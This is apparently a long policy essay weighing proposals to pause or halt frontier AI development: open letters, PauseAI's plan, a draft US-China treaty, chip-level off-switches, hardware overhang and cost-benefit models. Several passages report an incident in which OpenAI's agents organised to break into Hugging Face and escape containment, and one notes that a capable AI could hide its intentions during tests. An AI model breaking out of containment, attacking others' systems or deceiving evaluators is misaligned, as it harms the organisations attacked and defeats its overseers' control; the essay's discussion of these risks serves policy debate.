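The pause letter addressed companies first. The institute described them as a "very small pool of actors" and believed they would like a pause but feared falling behind. A public commitment by all of them would remove that fear. This reasoning is reasonable for a race among four or five firms, but the plan depended on every firm joining, and none did. The letter proposed a government moratorium as a fallback but gave no details.

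Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to stop voluntarily. His moratorium would bind states and armies as well as companies, and he wanted governments to be willing to enforce it with air strikes on unauthorised data centres. He has not softened the demand since. In September 2025 he said he would consider his book on the subject a success if it contributed to an effective treaty shutting AI down, and called anything less "a sad little consolation prize" (The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*).

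PauseAI wants all UN member states to sign its treaty, but it also says that the United States, or even California alone, should pause immediately. It concedes that no country will give up its competitive advantage for long while others continue. The two positions are compatible if a national pause is a way to start negotiations, which is roughly how da Rui and Fournes treat it. They write that pausing unilaterally is no long-term answer. They also call the pause "an instrument", which PauseAI would exchange for a better way to prevent catastrophe if one appeared. They ask for a pause anyway because they think a mass movement needs one clear demand.

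More countries could act on Aguirre's proposals. Finland cannot stop a company's training run in California, but it can bar the company from selling its products in Finland until they meet safety requirements. Aguirre also wants criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm. Neither measure would directly halt AGI development. A company that expected to earn enough elsewhere could accept exclusion from a small market, so the threat of exclusion would be weak unless large economies joined in.

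The British campaign has concentrated on legislators. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham's government in September 2026 to back a bill from the MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence. In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, a ControlAI article, Bilge and Miotti (2026) show why the group puts little faith in companies. OpenAI had announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its safety framework. A week later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assigned those ratings.

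### Six months, thirty years or never

The signatories called in 2023 for a pause of at least six months, during which labs and outside experts would write safety protocols to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They also called for new regulators, auditing and liability rules. The institute admitted that all of these would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but it hoped the pause would build the political will for them. The words "at least" allowed for an extension, though nobody said who would grant one or what the labs would have to show to restart on time.

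Yudkowsky's estimate was far longer. The field had taken more than sixty years to get from the first proposals for AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could very reasonably take at least half as long. He set no test for restarting. He wanted the limit on computation to keep falling, which suggests he did not expect to need such a test soon.

PauseAI says that if making AI reliably pursue what people want turns out to be impossible, nobody should ever train such systems. If someone finds a way, PauseAI would still allow them only under strong democratic control, because it considers superintelligence too powerful for one company or country. *Mitigating pause failures* explains that in the meantime the agency could approve some training runs so that researchers can learn how to make AI safe. The proposal is therefore closer to a very strict permit system than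 to a complete stop.

The staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that would make it possible to slow automated AI development on purpose. They did not ask for a halt of any length. Technical tools might include ways for rival companies to check one another's training runs, since without such checks no company could trust the others to slow down. The statement does not say who would decide to use the tools, or on what evidence, and it does not mention public consent.

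The signatories seem to have had different hopes for the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that, to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote more cautiously of a "possible need" for coordination, but wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government. OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the statement, which did not require them to change their training schedules.

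The same ambiguity makes such statements useful to people who want much more. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), a newsletter from the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, quoted the sentence with approval. It then urged readers to ask their representatives for an international halt, which Anthropic had not proposed.

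### Who could lift the 2025 ban

The 2025 signatories set two conditions for lifting their ban but defined neither. They did not say who would certify "broad scientific consensus," what share of scientists would count as broad, or what level of risk would be acceptable. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 AI researchers, 900 might put the chance of catastrophe from a planned superintelligence at 1% and 100 might put it at 20%. Nine in ten would agree that the risk is low, but the average estimate would be 2.9%, and even 1% is an enormous risk if the catastrophe is extinction. Two honest people could disagree about whether this survey met the condition.

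The choice of scientists also matters, because those who know most about frontier models tend to work for the companies that build them. A panel would lack information without them, but including them would give interested parties a vote.

The condition requires a consensus among scientists that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably". Proof that a safe design exists would not be enough if scientists doubted that a company racing its rivals would follow it. They would have to judge how companies and governments would behave as well as the technology, and their expertise covers only part of that.

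Other proposals give the decision to an institution. PauseAI proposes an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty under which AI safety institutes, the bodies that evaluate advanced models, would trigger a pause when they judged the risks unacceptable. If the institutes disagreed, development would continue under that treaty, whereas the ban in the 2025 statement would stay in place if scientists disagreed.

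Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected to the condition. He wrote that he would have stayed silent if the signatories had said "we shouldn't do this ever", but he did not understand how existing research could proceed under a rule of "until proven safe". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised because he had assumed the condition was a concession to people like Ball. Ball has a point, since scientists may need to experiment with increasingly capable systems to learn whether superintelligence can be safe, and the statement does not say how far they could go. PauseAI's approved training runs are one answer. Mowshowitz, who also signed, doubts that anyone could ever prove superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level, which again raises the question of who decides what is acceptable.

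"Strong public buy-in" is even harder to define. The signatories did not say which public they meant. If 70% of Americans approved of a project and 70% of Indians opposed it, an American company could claim public support even though most of the people asked might oppose it. A referendum, a vote in a legislature and a citizens' assembly could also give three different answers. The institute used an opinion poll at the launch to show that the public did not want superintelligence. By that standard, a later poll could presumably show that buy-in exists, but lifting the ban because of one favourable poll would be reckless, because the public could not withdraw its consent once superintelligence existed.

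Companies would also have a strong incentive to generate buy-in. Kokotajlo remembered hearing at OpenAI that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI", or people would be angry and not let it be built. The 2025 wording does not require the public to be well informed, so a successful advertising campaign might satisfy it.

Because the conditions are so open-ended, signatories disagree about what they signed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the statement "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Who is right depends on whether anyone could meet the conditions. The statement amounts to a demanding safety rule if scientists could agree within a decade, but to a permanent ban if they never could.

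Its defenders say that a short statement does not need to settle all this. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that people can first establish that many of them share a goal, then work out the policy. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute pointed out that campaigners rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour rules are far easier to implement. The comparison also overlooks that the 2025 signatories set conditions for ending their ban, namely approval by experts and the public, so somebody has to be able to tell when those conditions are met. Campaigners against child labour never proposed to allow it again, so they could leave the definitions to legislators. Legislators have begun to draft definitions of what they would prohibit in AI, for instance in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress.

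### The objection from AI ethics researchers

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who also want AI companies restrained. The 2023 letter's first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the dangers of large language models. Three days after the letter came out, four of that paper's authors rejected it in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions about AI, and they liked some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media. But they thought the letter exaggerated what AI could do and drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing.

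The harms they had in mind included the exploitation of workers, the theft of data to train commercial products, and a flood of synthetic media. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and be accountable for what their products generate. They also wanted the people AI already affects to have a say, such as artists whose work companies had taken and workers traumatised by filtering models' outputs. Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) made a milder case, arguing that researchers with limited resources should deal with more urgent harms first.

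The institute answered that the two sets of problems were "not mutually exclusive", and listed its support for the EU's AI Act and for consumer protection in the United States. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which organised the one-sentence statement, said it would be reckless either to prioritise only present harms or to ignore them (Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*). The letter partly supports this reply, since it called for audits and for liability for harm caused by AI, but it did not mention underpaid workers or artists. Neither side offered evidence on whether worry about extinction crowds out worry about exploitation.

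The other complaint is that warnings of doom flatter the companies by making their products seem powerful. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the executives who signed in May 2023 to someone shouting "hold me back!" In May 2026 Emily Bender, another of the four, still described such warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

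This criticism fits some of the calls much better than others. Altman could endorse a sentence about extinction without giving anything up, and perhaps to his advantage, and the companies that endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* took little risk. But a demand that governments close OpenAI's data centres does not flatter the company. The charge that the claims are unsubstantiated is also weaker now, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two months after Bender's remark.

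Gebru and colleagues also argued that describing AI as a mind with its own powers shifts responsibility away from the people who build it, and the attack did not weaken that argument. Aguirre now uses the kind of language they disliked, saying that the companies' products are "escaping containment and committing crimes", though he also wants to hold executives criminally liable. Gebru and colleagues objected, too, to treating AI progress as a preordained path "where our only choice is how fast to run". That objection applies most directly to the AI company staff of 2026, who asked for a way to control the speed of AI development but left its direction to their employers.

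## What a pause would buy and what it would cost

A pause is worth having only if people use the time for work they could not finish while AI kept improving. Supporters usually have four kinds of work in mind. Researchers would work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue what people intend. Companies would tighten security to stop outsiders from stealing models and models from breaking out of tests. Legislators could write rules before the technology changed again, and the public could debate what it wants from AI, if anything.

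When Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the world should have the option to pause, it mentioned alignment research and "societal structures". The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) called this "pretty convenient", since Anthropic's revenue would keep coming in while its competitors stood still. That is a reason to ask whom a particular pause would favour, but the time could still be useful, depending largely on what the companies' staff did with it. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company that pauses capabilities work should move its capabilities researchers to alignment and to its products. If they all went to products, the pause would do little for safety.

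### What researchers could have learned in 2023

Amodei now wants AI development to slow, but he thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently on their own, deceive people to any serious extent or carry out significant cyberattacks. He compares looking for alignment problems in them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can observe and try to correct, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Nora Belrose made a similar point in 2023 in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, arguing that a pause would force alignment researchers to test their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models.

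The Hugging Face attack supports them, because nobody could have learned from GPT-4 how hundreds of agents would organise themselves to break into a company. But Amodei's argument provides no stopping point, since researchers will always learn more from next year's models than from this year's. It also applies mainly to alignment research. Legislators can hold hearings, and diplomats can work out how to inspect a data centre, without a dangerous model to study. Both jobs take years, so the people who asked for a pause in 2023 could fairly say they were starting on time.

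Advocates of a longer halt also think one or two years would be far too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) expects that it will take many years to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even if AI speeds up the research. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

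Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Slowing from 90 km/h to 50 does not help if the driver cannot see the edge: "You need to stop the car!" The comparison assumes that nobody will see the danger coming. The Hugging Face attack is mixed evidence for that assumption. It surprised OpenAI, but it was a visible failure that came before any catastrophe, and researchers learned from it.

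Short delays gain very little time. Lifland modelled a rule that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research. In his median projection, the rule would delay full automation of that research by only about two months.

### A break-even sum

Amodei hopes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about what AI can do, a pause would delay cures, and people would die as a result.

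About 60 million people die each year, out of about 8.2 billion. Suppose AI could prevent every one of those deaths from the day it arrived. A year's delay would then cost 60 million lives, while extinction would cost 8.2 billion. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.73%. So the delay would pay for itself in present lives if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.3%. If AI could prevent only half of all deaths, a cut of about 0.4 points would be enough. Longer delays need proportionally larger cuts:

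| Length of delay | Cut in extinction risk needed if AI could prevent every death | Cut needed if AI could prevent half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.7 percentage points | 0.4 |
| 5 years | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 10 years | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| 30 years | 22 | 11 |

Someone who puts the risk at 10% could not justify a delay of more than about 14 years this way, even if the delay removed the risk completely. A delay of at least thirty years, which is Yudkowsky's estimate, would have to reduce the risk by at least 22 percentage points. Someone who expects extinction without the delay could still justify it.

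Lost economic growth is another cost of a pause. If AI would raise world growth from 3% a year to 6%, a one-year delay would leave people about 3% poorer at every later date than they would have been without it. But most of the proposed halts would leave existing models in use, so people would lose only the growth that better models could have added.

### Bostrom's models of when to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out the most detailed version of this trade-off in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. The operation stands for developing superintelligence, and refusing it is not safe either, since 170,000 people die every day.

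He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that medicine developed by superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. They would then live for about 1,400 more years on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would fall to 33%.

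These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom also calculates how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. Let p be the risk of extinction from launching today, r the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ the yearly death rate now and m₁ the rate after a successful launch. People alive today can expect the most years of life if the launch comes after t years, where

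t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately if t is negative. Suppose the risk starts at 20%. If research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, the best choice is to launch at once. If it removes 10% a year, the best wait is about eight months. At 50% a year it is about two and a half years, but at 90% it is only about 15 months. Waiting achieves little when research is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary when it is very fast.

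Bostrom's method overstates how many people would die during a short delay. He gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which produces the average of 40 remaining years. Most deaths occur among the old, and only about 0.7% of people die each year. In the 5% example, research would cut the risk from 20% to 19% in the first year. By the simple sum above, that one-point cut is enough to justify waiting, yet under Bostrom's formula the best choice is to launch immediately. Replacing his 2.5% with the actual death rate gives a wait of about eleven years. That is too long, because death rates would rise as today's population aged, but the gap between the two results is large enough to undermine any precise recommendation.

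In his more elaborate models, the best strategy is to move quickly to AGI and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can examine the actual system. This supports Amodei's view that late pauses are worth more than early ones, although he assumed the rates of progress in the models rather than measuring them. The plan also depends on developers containing the system while they study it, which OpenAI failed to do before the Hugging Face attack.

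Bostrom's point about testing is more robust. When he adds safety tests to the model, launching after good results and waiting after bad ones does better than fixing a launch date in advance. A pause with conditions for restarting is therefore better than a fixed six-month pause, if the tests are informative and someone acts on them.

### What the sums leave out

The simple sum's largest omission is future people. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent the births of everyone who might have lived later. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that, for a utilitarian who counts future people equally, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. The simple sum would justify a delay of about 16 months for the same cut.

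Bostrom had already said in his 2014 book that concern for present people favours speed, according to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 27*. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he told a critic that he would not defend counting only present people as the correct view, but thought it could be one part of a more plausible view.

Delaying AGI carries risk even if we give weight to future people, because something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs these other dangers against the risk from AGI and finds that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

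The sum also includes only the number of lives, not their quality or length. If AI made life much better as well as longer, people would lose more by waiting. On the other hand, people might survive under AI systems that had taken power from them, which would be a disaster but would not count as a loss in the sum. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and his recommended waits become longer when he allows for this reluctance.

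A pause would also benefit some people and harm others. A terminally ill patient may have nothing to lose from haste, while a healthy child could lose seventy years of life. Bostrom concludes that the old, sick and poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. Häggström finds the case for speed abhorrent, even though he was 58 when he wrote *Full speed ahead* and probably has fewer years left than the average person in Bostrom's model.

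Finally, the sum assumes that delay lowers the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei objects to treating the danger as a roll of the dice with fixed odds, because the odds depend on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. A year's delay in which nobody did useful safety work would lead to just as many deaths and bring no benefit. A pause could even raise the risk, for instance if development moved to China or into secret military programmes.

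### Stored-up computing power

Chips could keep improving during a pause on AI training. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, describes a hypothetical five-year ban on progress in AI capabilities during which they do. When the ban ends, companies can suddenly train with far more compute than before. AI might then improve much faster than it would have without the ban, and safety researchers would have less time to react. This stored-up potential is usually called a hardware overhang. Better algorithms could accumulate in the same way.

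The size of the jump depends on assumptions about chips. A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* supposed that three new generations of chips would appear during a three-year pause, each four times as powerful as the last, so the same money would buy 64 times as much computing. That seems far too high, because the long-run price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years. At that rate, the same money would buy two to three times as much after three years. However, companies could also stockpile chips during a pause, since a limit on training runs would not cancel their existing orders.

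It is also uncertain how quickly developers could turn the extra compute into better AI. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes: companies might catch up with where they would have been without the pause, or resume at their old pace and stay behind by its full length. It places the truth somewhere in between. Heninger looked for cases of overhang in other technologies and found none, which is some evidence against a complete catch-up.

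Even a fast rebound could leave researchers with more time overall. Suppose AI would become dangerous in three years without a pause. If development stopped for five years and then took only one more to reach the same point, researchers would have six years instead of three. The main post in *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues more generally that critics of a pause need to show that the rebound would outweigh the delay. It could if most useful alignment work requires models close to the dangerous level, as Amodei believes, because researchers would then have to fit most of their work into the one year after the pause. Regulators could reduce this danger by raising the limit on training gradually, or by also limiting the supply of chips.

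### A pause that never ends

Not all moratoriums end on schedule. Biologists suspended some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and resumed them under safety rules within a few years. In 2014, the US government stopped funding some research that makes viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the restriction in 2017. But after the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on its older nuclear reactors and eventually closed all its nuclear power stations. Regulation can also cause long delays without a ban. Nuclear power remained legal in the United States, but capacity has barely grown since 1990, partly because regulators kept adding requirements.

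An AI pause could drag on if governments demanded proof of safety. Developers might never be able to supply it, because a sufficiently capable AI could hide its intentions during tests. Workers who feared for their jobs might oppose a restart whatever the tests found. Unused compute would also accumulate, making a restart look more dangerous each year.

Bostrom adds that people might keep putting off the launch, as a swimmer hesitates to get into cold water. Even without such hesitation, the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting, because by the time they were old, younger people with the same preference would have replaced them. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he worries more about it under a single dominant country or an international body with wide discretion.

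Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that a pause would last for an extremely long time. She compares the worry to refusing to let anyone put out a fire on your clothes in case you can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, she argues, future people will not forget about it. This is a good answer to the fear of a permanent ban, but a less complete one to the fear of a long pause. If a five-year pause lasted for thirty, many of the people who might have benefited from AGI would die before it was built.

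A long pause would also become harder to enforce. If the price of computing kept halving every two to three years, a policy that made chips ten times as expensive would lose its effect within about seven to ten years. Governments would then have to monitor smaller and smaller computers. Bostrom warns that this could push the world towards totalitarianism.

A pause by one leading company carries less of this risk, because it ends when a competitor catches up. Irving's version would end if others did not join. A legal pause could expire unless legislators voted to renew it, but training might then restart before anyone had made it safe. Strict global enforcement would prevent cheating, but it would also remove the competition that might otherwise force a restart.

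### Preparing society instead

A different response is to focus less on the speed of AI development and more on society's ability to cope with the results. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects. They argue that many AI executives and some of their fiercest critics both make the mistake of treating capability as what matters most, which leads the executives to promise rapid cures and the critics to concentrate on slowing the technology.

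AI may soon design drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives an example of why hospitals are cautious about using AI. A tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

If a pause delayed the design of a drug by a year, the cure would arrive a year later, even if every drug needed eight years of testing. A pause would do less harm if AI had already proposed more drugs than hospitals could test, because another year of AI progress would then mostly lengthen the queue for trials. In that case, speeding up trials would save more lives than speeding up AI.

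Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. But they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work even when someone misuses a model or a developer fails to align it. They call this resilience and consider it the most neglected defence. Resilience could include repairing vulnerable software faster or improving surveillance for new diseases. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) makes a similar distinction between restricting dangerous capabilities and helping society adapt to them.

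Many resilience measures would be useful even if fears about superintelligence turned out to be wrong. They also avoid most of the problems of a pause, since nobody has to stop training or negotiate a restart. However, governments have been reluctant to pay for them, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* acknowledges. Better software and disease surveillance might also do little against a superintelligence trying to defeat them. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI is about to improve itself that far. In their tests, AI agents could not yet carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Amodei, who sees AI speeding up research inside his own company, thinks there is much less time.

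## How a halt could be enforced between rival companies and countries

A pause gains time only if all the leading developers keep to it. A government can enforce one within its own country by licensing training runs, prosecuting companies that break the rules, and ordering cloud providers, which rent out chips over the internet, to refuse those companies service. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such refusals as possible today. But a company can move to a provider in a country with looser rules, and a company with its own chips needs no provider. Rival companies could also check one another's compliance, for instance through embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with access like an employee's.

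No government has the power to enforce a halt on another. A halt that covered both American and Chinese companies would need an agreement that each side could verify without trusting the other, and a way to deter cheating.

### The November 2025 draft agreement

Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI drafted a full agreement in fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They describe its numbers as best guesses. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement. Both would have to consent to any decision, and either could veto the technical body that did the daily work. Other countries could join and recommend amendments but not vote on them. This may be awkward for people who want a halt because a few executives now decide for everyone, since the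 agreement would give that power to two governments.

The draft would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit ten times stricter than PauseAI's. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to open its code and data to review, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Below 10²², anyone could train freely. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. The technical body could make exceptions for safe uses such as self-driving cars.

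Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They also admit nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They chose a cautious limit on training, about a third of the amount the Chinese company DeepSeek used for V3, a model near the frontier in mid-2025.

To enforce the limits, inspectors would need to know where the chips are. The draft covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would have 120 days to register its clusters and bring them into facilities open to inspection. Owners would keep their chips but would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any. Broken chips would count until inspectors certified their destruction.

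Authorities would start with the largest clusters, which could break the limit fastest:

| Cluster size, in H100s or equivalent | Time needed to reach 10²⁴ operations | Target date for registering it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 |

For most cluster sizes, the target date is about when a cheater could finish a forbidden training run. But the two years allowed for the smallest clusters contradict the treaty text, which gives countries 120 days for clusters of every size. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of around 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be hard to find. They also estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

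Once chips have been located, inspectors would need to check what they are being used for. They would work on site, using tamper-proof cameras and readings of power use and network traffic, and could rerun declared work to see whether it gave the declared result. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables would obstruct training while still allowing finished models to run. If inspectors still could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. Military and intelligence sites could get less intrusive checks, which would make countries more willing to sign the agreement but would also make cheating easier.

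New chips are easier to track because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print them. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop producing AI chips.

To keep more efficient methods from weakening the limits on computing, the draft would ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train and research on training across scattered sites. It would also restrict the design of more efficient AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

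To enforce restrictions on AI research, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This might be feasible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are thought critical. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no way to avoid it. They concede that a few people trying an unconventional approach on ordinary computers would be hard to detect.

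A country that suspected a hidden project could request a challenge inspection. The suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval, and would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. But the council must approve each one by consensus, so China could block an inspection of a Chinese site and the United States could block an American one. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this part of the draft, avoids this problem because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues instead rely partly on each side's own satellites and spies, and on whistleblowers, who could get asylum in member countries.

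A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then require more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Countries that had never joined would face the same threat. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. However, Iran had no nuclear weapons. The threat of force is least believable between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because both could respond with nuclear weapons.

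A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to give up or disable its covered chips. It would still risk attack if it later tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that penalties did not stop North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and later tested a bomb.

The agreement has no end date and could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for lifting the restrictions:

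- alignment researchers have solved problems successfully for years
- experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous AI
- an internationally monitored project is ready to proceed cautiously

The proposal leaves the details open. Its conditions for lifting the restrictions do not include public support, although it cites the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which requires public support before a ban is lifted. Because amendments need consensus, either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place after the other had concluded they were unnecessary.

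Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, that inspectors might leak secrets, and that people would forgo the benefits of better models. They saw no political will for the agreement in 2025, so they propose building up to it, starting with measures such as hotlines between the two governments and limited declarations about chips.

### Building the limits into the chips

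David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, would rely more on hardware. He argues that a ban on new data centres would not be enough. Companies could still train AI in the ones they have. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) proposes a "hardwired" pause, which he developed with a team of 26 researchers. Factories would stop making chips that can train AI and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can only run approved models. A smuggler could not use these chips to train AI.

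Krueger believes this would work even if China couldn't be trusted, because a government that wanted to cheat would have to hide a large stock of today's chips or build a secret factory, either of which would be extremely difficult. His team estimates that governments could find and control more than 99.9% of existing chips.

Even 0.1% could be dangerous, because the risk depends on the number of missing chips rather than their share of the total. Out of every ten million H100s, that is 10,000 chips. Anyone who gathered those in one place could reach the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. Today's frontier models take far more computing than that to train, so the missing chips would matter most if training came to need less.

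Inference-only chips could also run models that do AI research. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft agreement, warns in a follow-up, *The Closing Window* (2026), that such models could improve algorithms quickly without any new training. Krueger's plan would prevent this only if officials kept such models off the approved list, including some that frontier companies already use.

His plan would also take time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace the old. Until then, governments would have to monitor existing chips much as the draft agreement proposes. *AI breakout time*, an online proposal to control chip production through ASML, accepts this too. It argues for starting with ASML because officials can trace the sale of a $400 million machine more easily than the sale of a $40,000 chip.

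Governments could also keep the power to switch chips off after they are sold. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips with thousands of small circuits that check for permission to operate. A circuit generates a random number, and the licensing authority signs it with a secret key. The circuit then uses a matching public key built into the chip to check the signature. An old licence will not work, because the odds that a new number matches any of 36 trillion earlier ones are about one in 10²⁵.

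If chips needed licences from both the United States and China to run, either country could shut down the other's chips after a breach. Scher and colleagues mention this option but leave it out of their draft. Threatening a shutdown would be more believable than threatening an air strike, because a shutdown would kill nobody directly. But each government would also gain the power to shut down much of the other's economy, and might use it in an unrelated dispute.

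### The fear that China will overtake

The usual objection to a halt is that a country that stops will lose to one that does not. In American debates, that rival is nearly always China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute noted that Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, had announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

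Many people who want AI to slow down doubt that one country could do it alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Even if China joined, they expected the next country to catch up within a couple of years unless someone stopped it. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), an online explainer for people who favour a slowdown, also concludes that a unilateral slowdown does not work. Amodei earlier called a pause infeasible and undesirable. He now says he would support one only if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026).

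The objection is strong against a long American halt that China does not match. It is weaker against a short one, because a country with a six-month lead can stop for nearly six months without falling behind, although it would use up its lead. It applies to a mutual halt only if China would refuse to join or would cheat. Whether fear of cheating makes racing sensible depends on what each country could gain or lose.

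### A simple game with numbers

Suppose that two equally capable countries each decide whether to pause or race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers in this table are invented scores for how good each result is for the country making the choice:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 4 | 0 |
| **Country races** | 5 × chance of keeping control of its AI | 2 |

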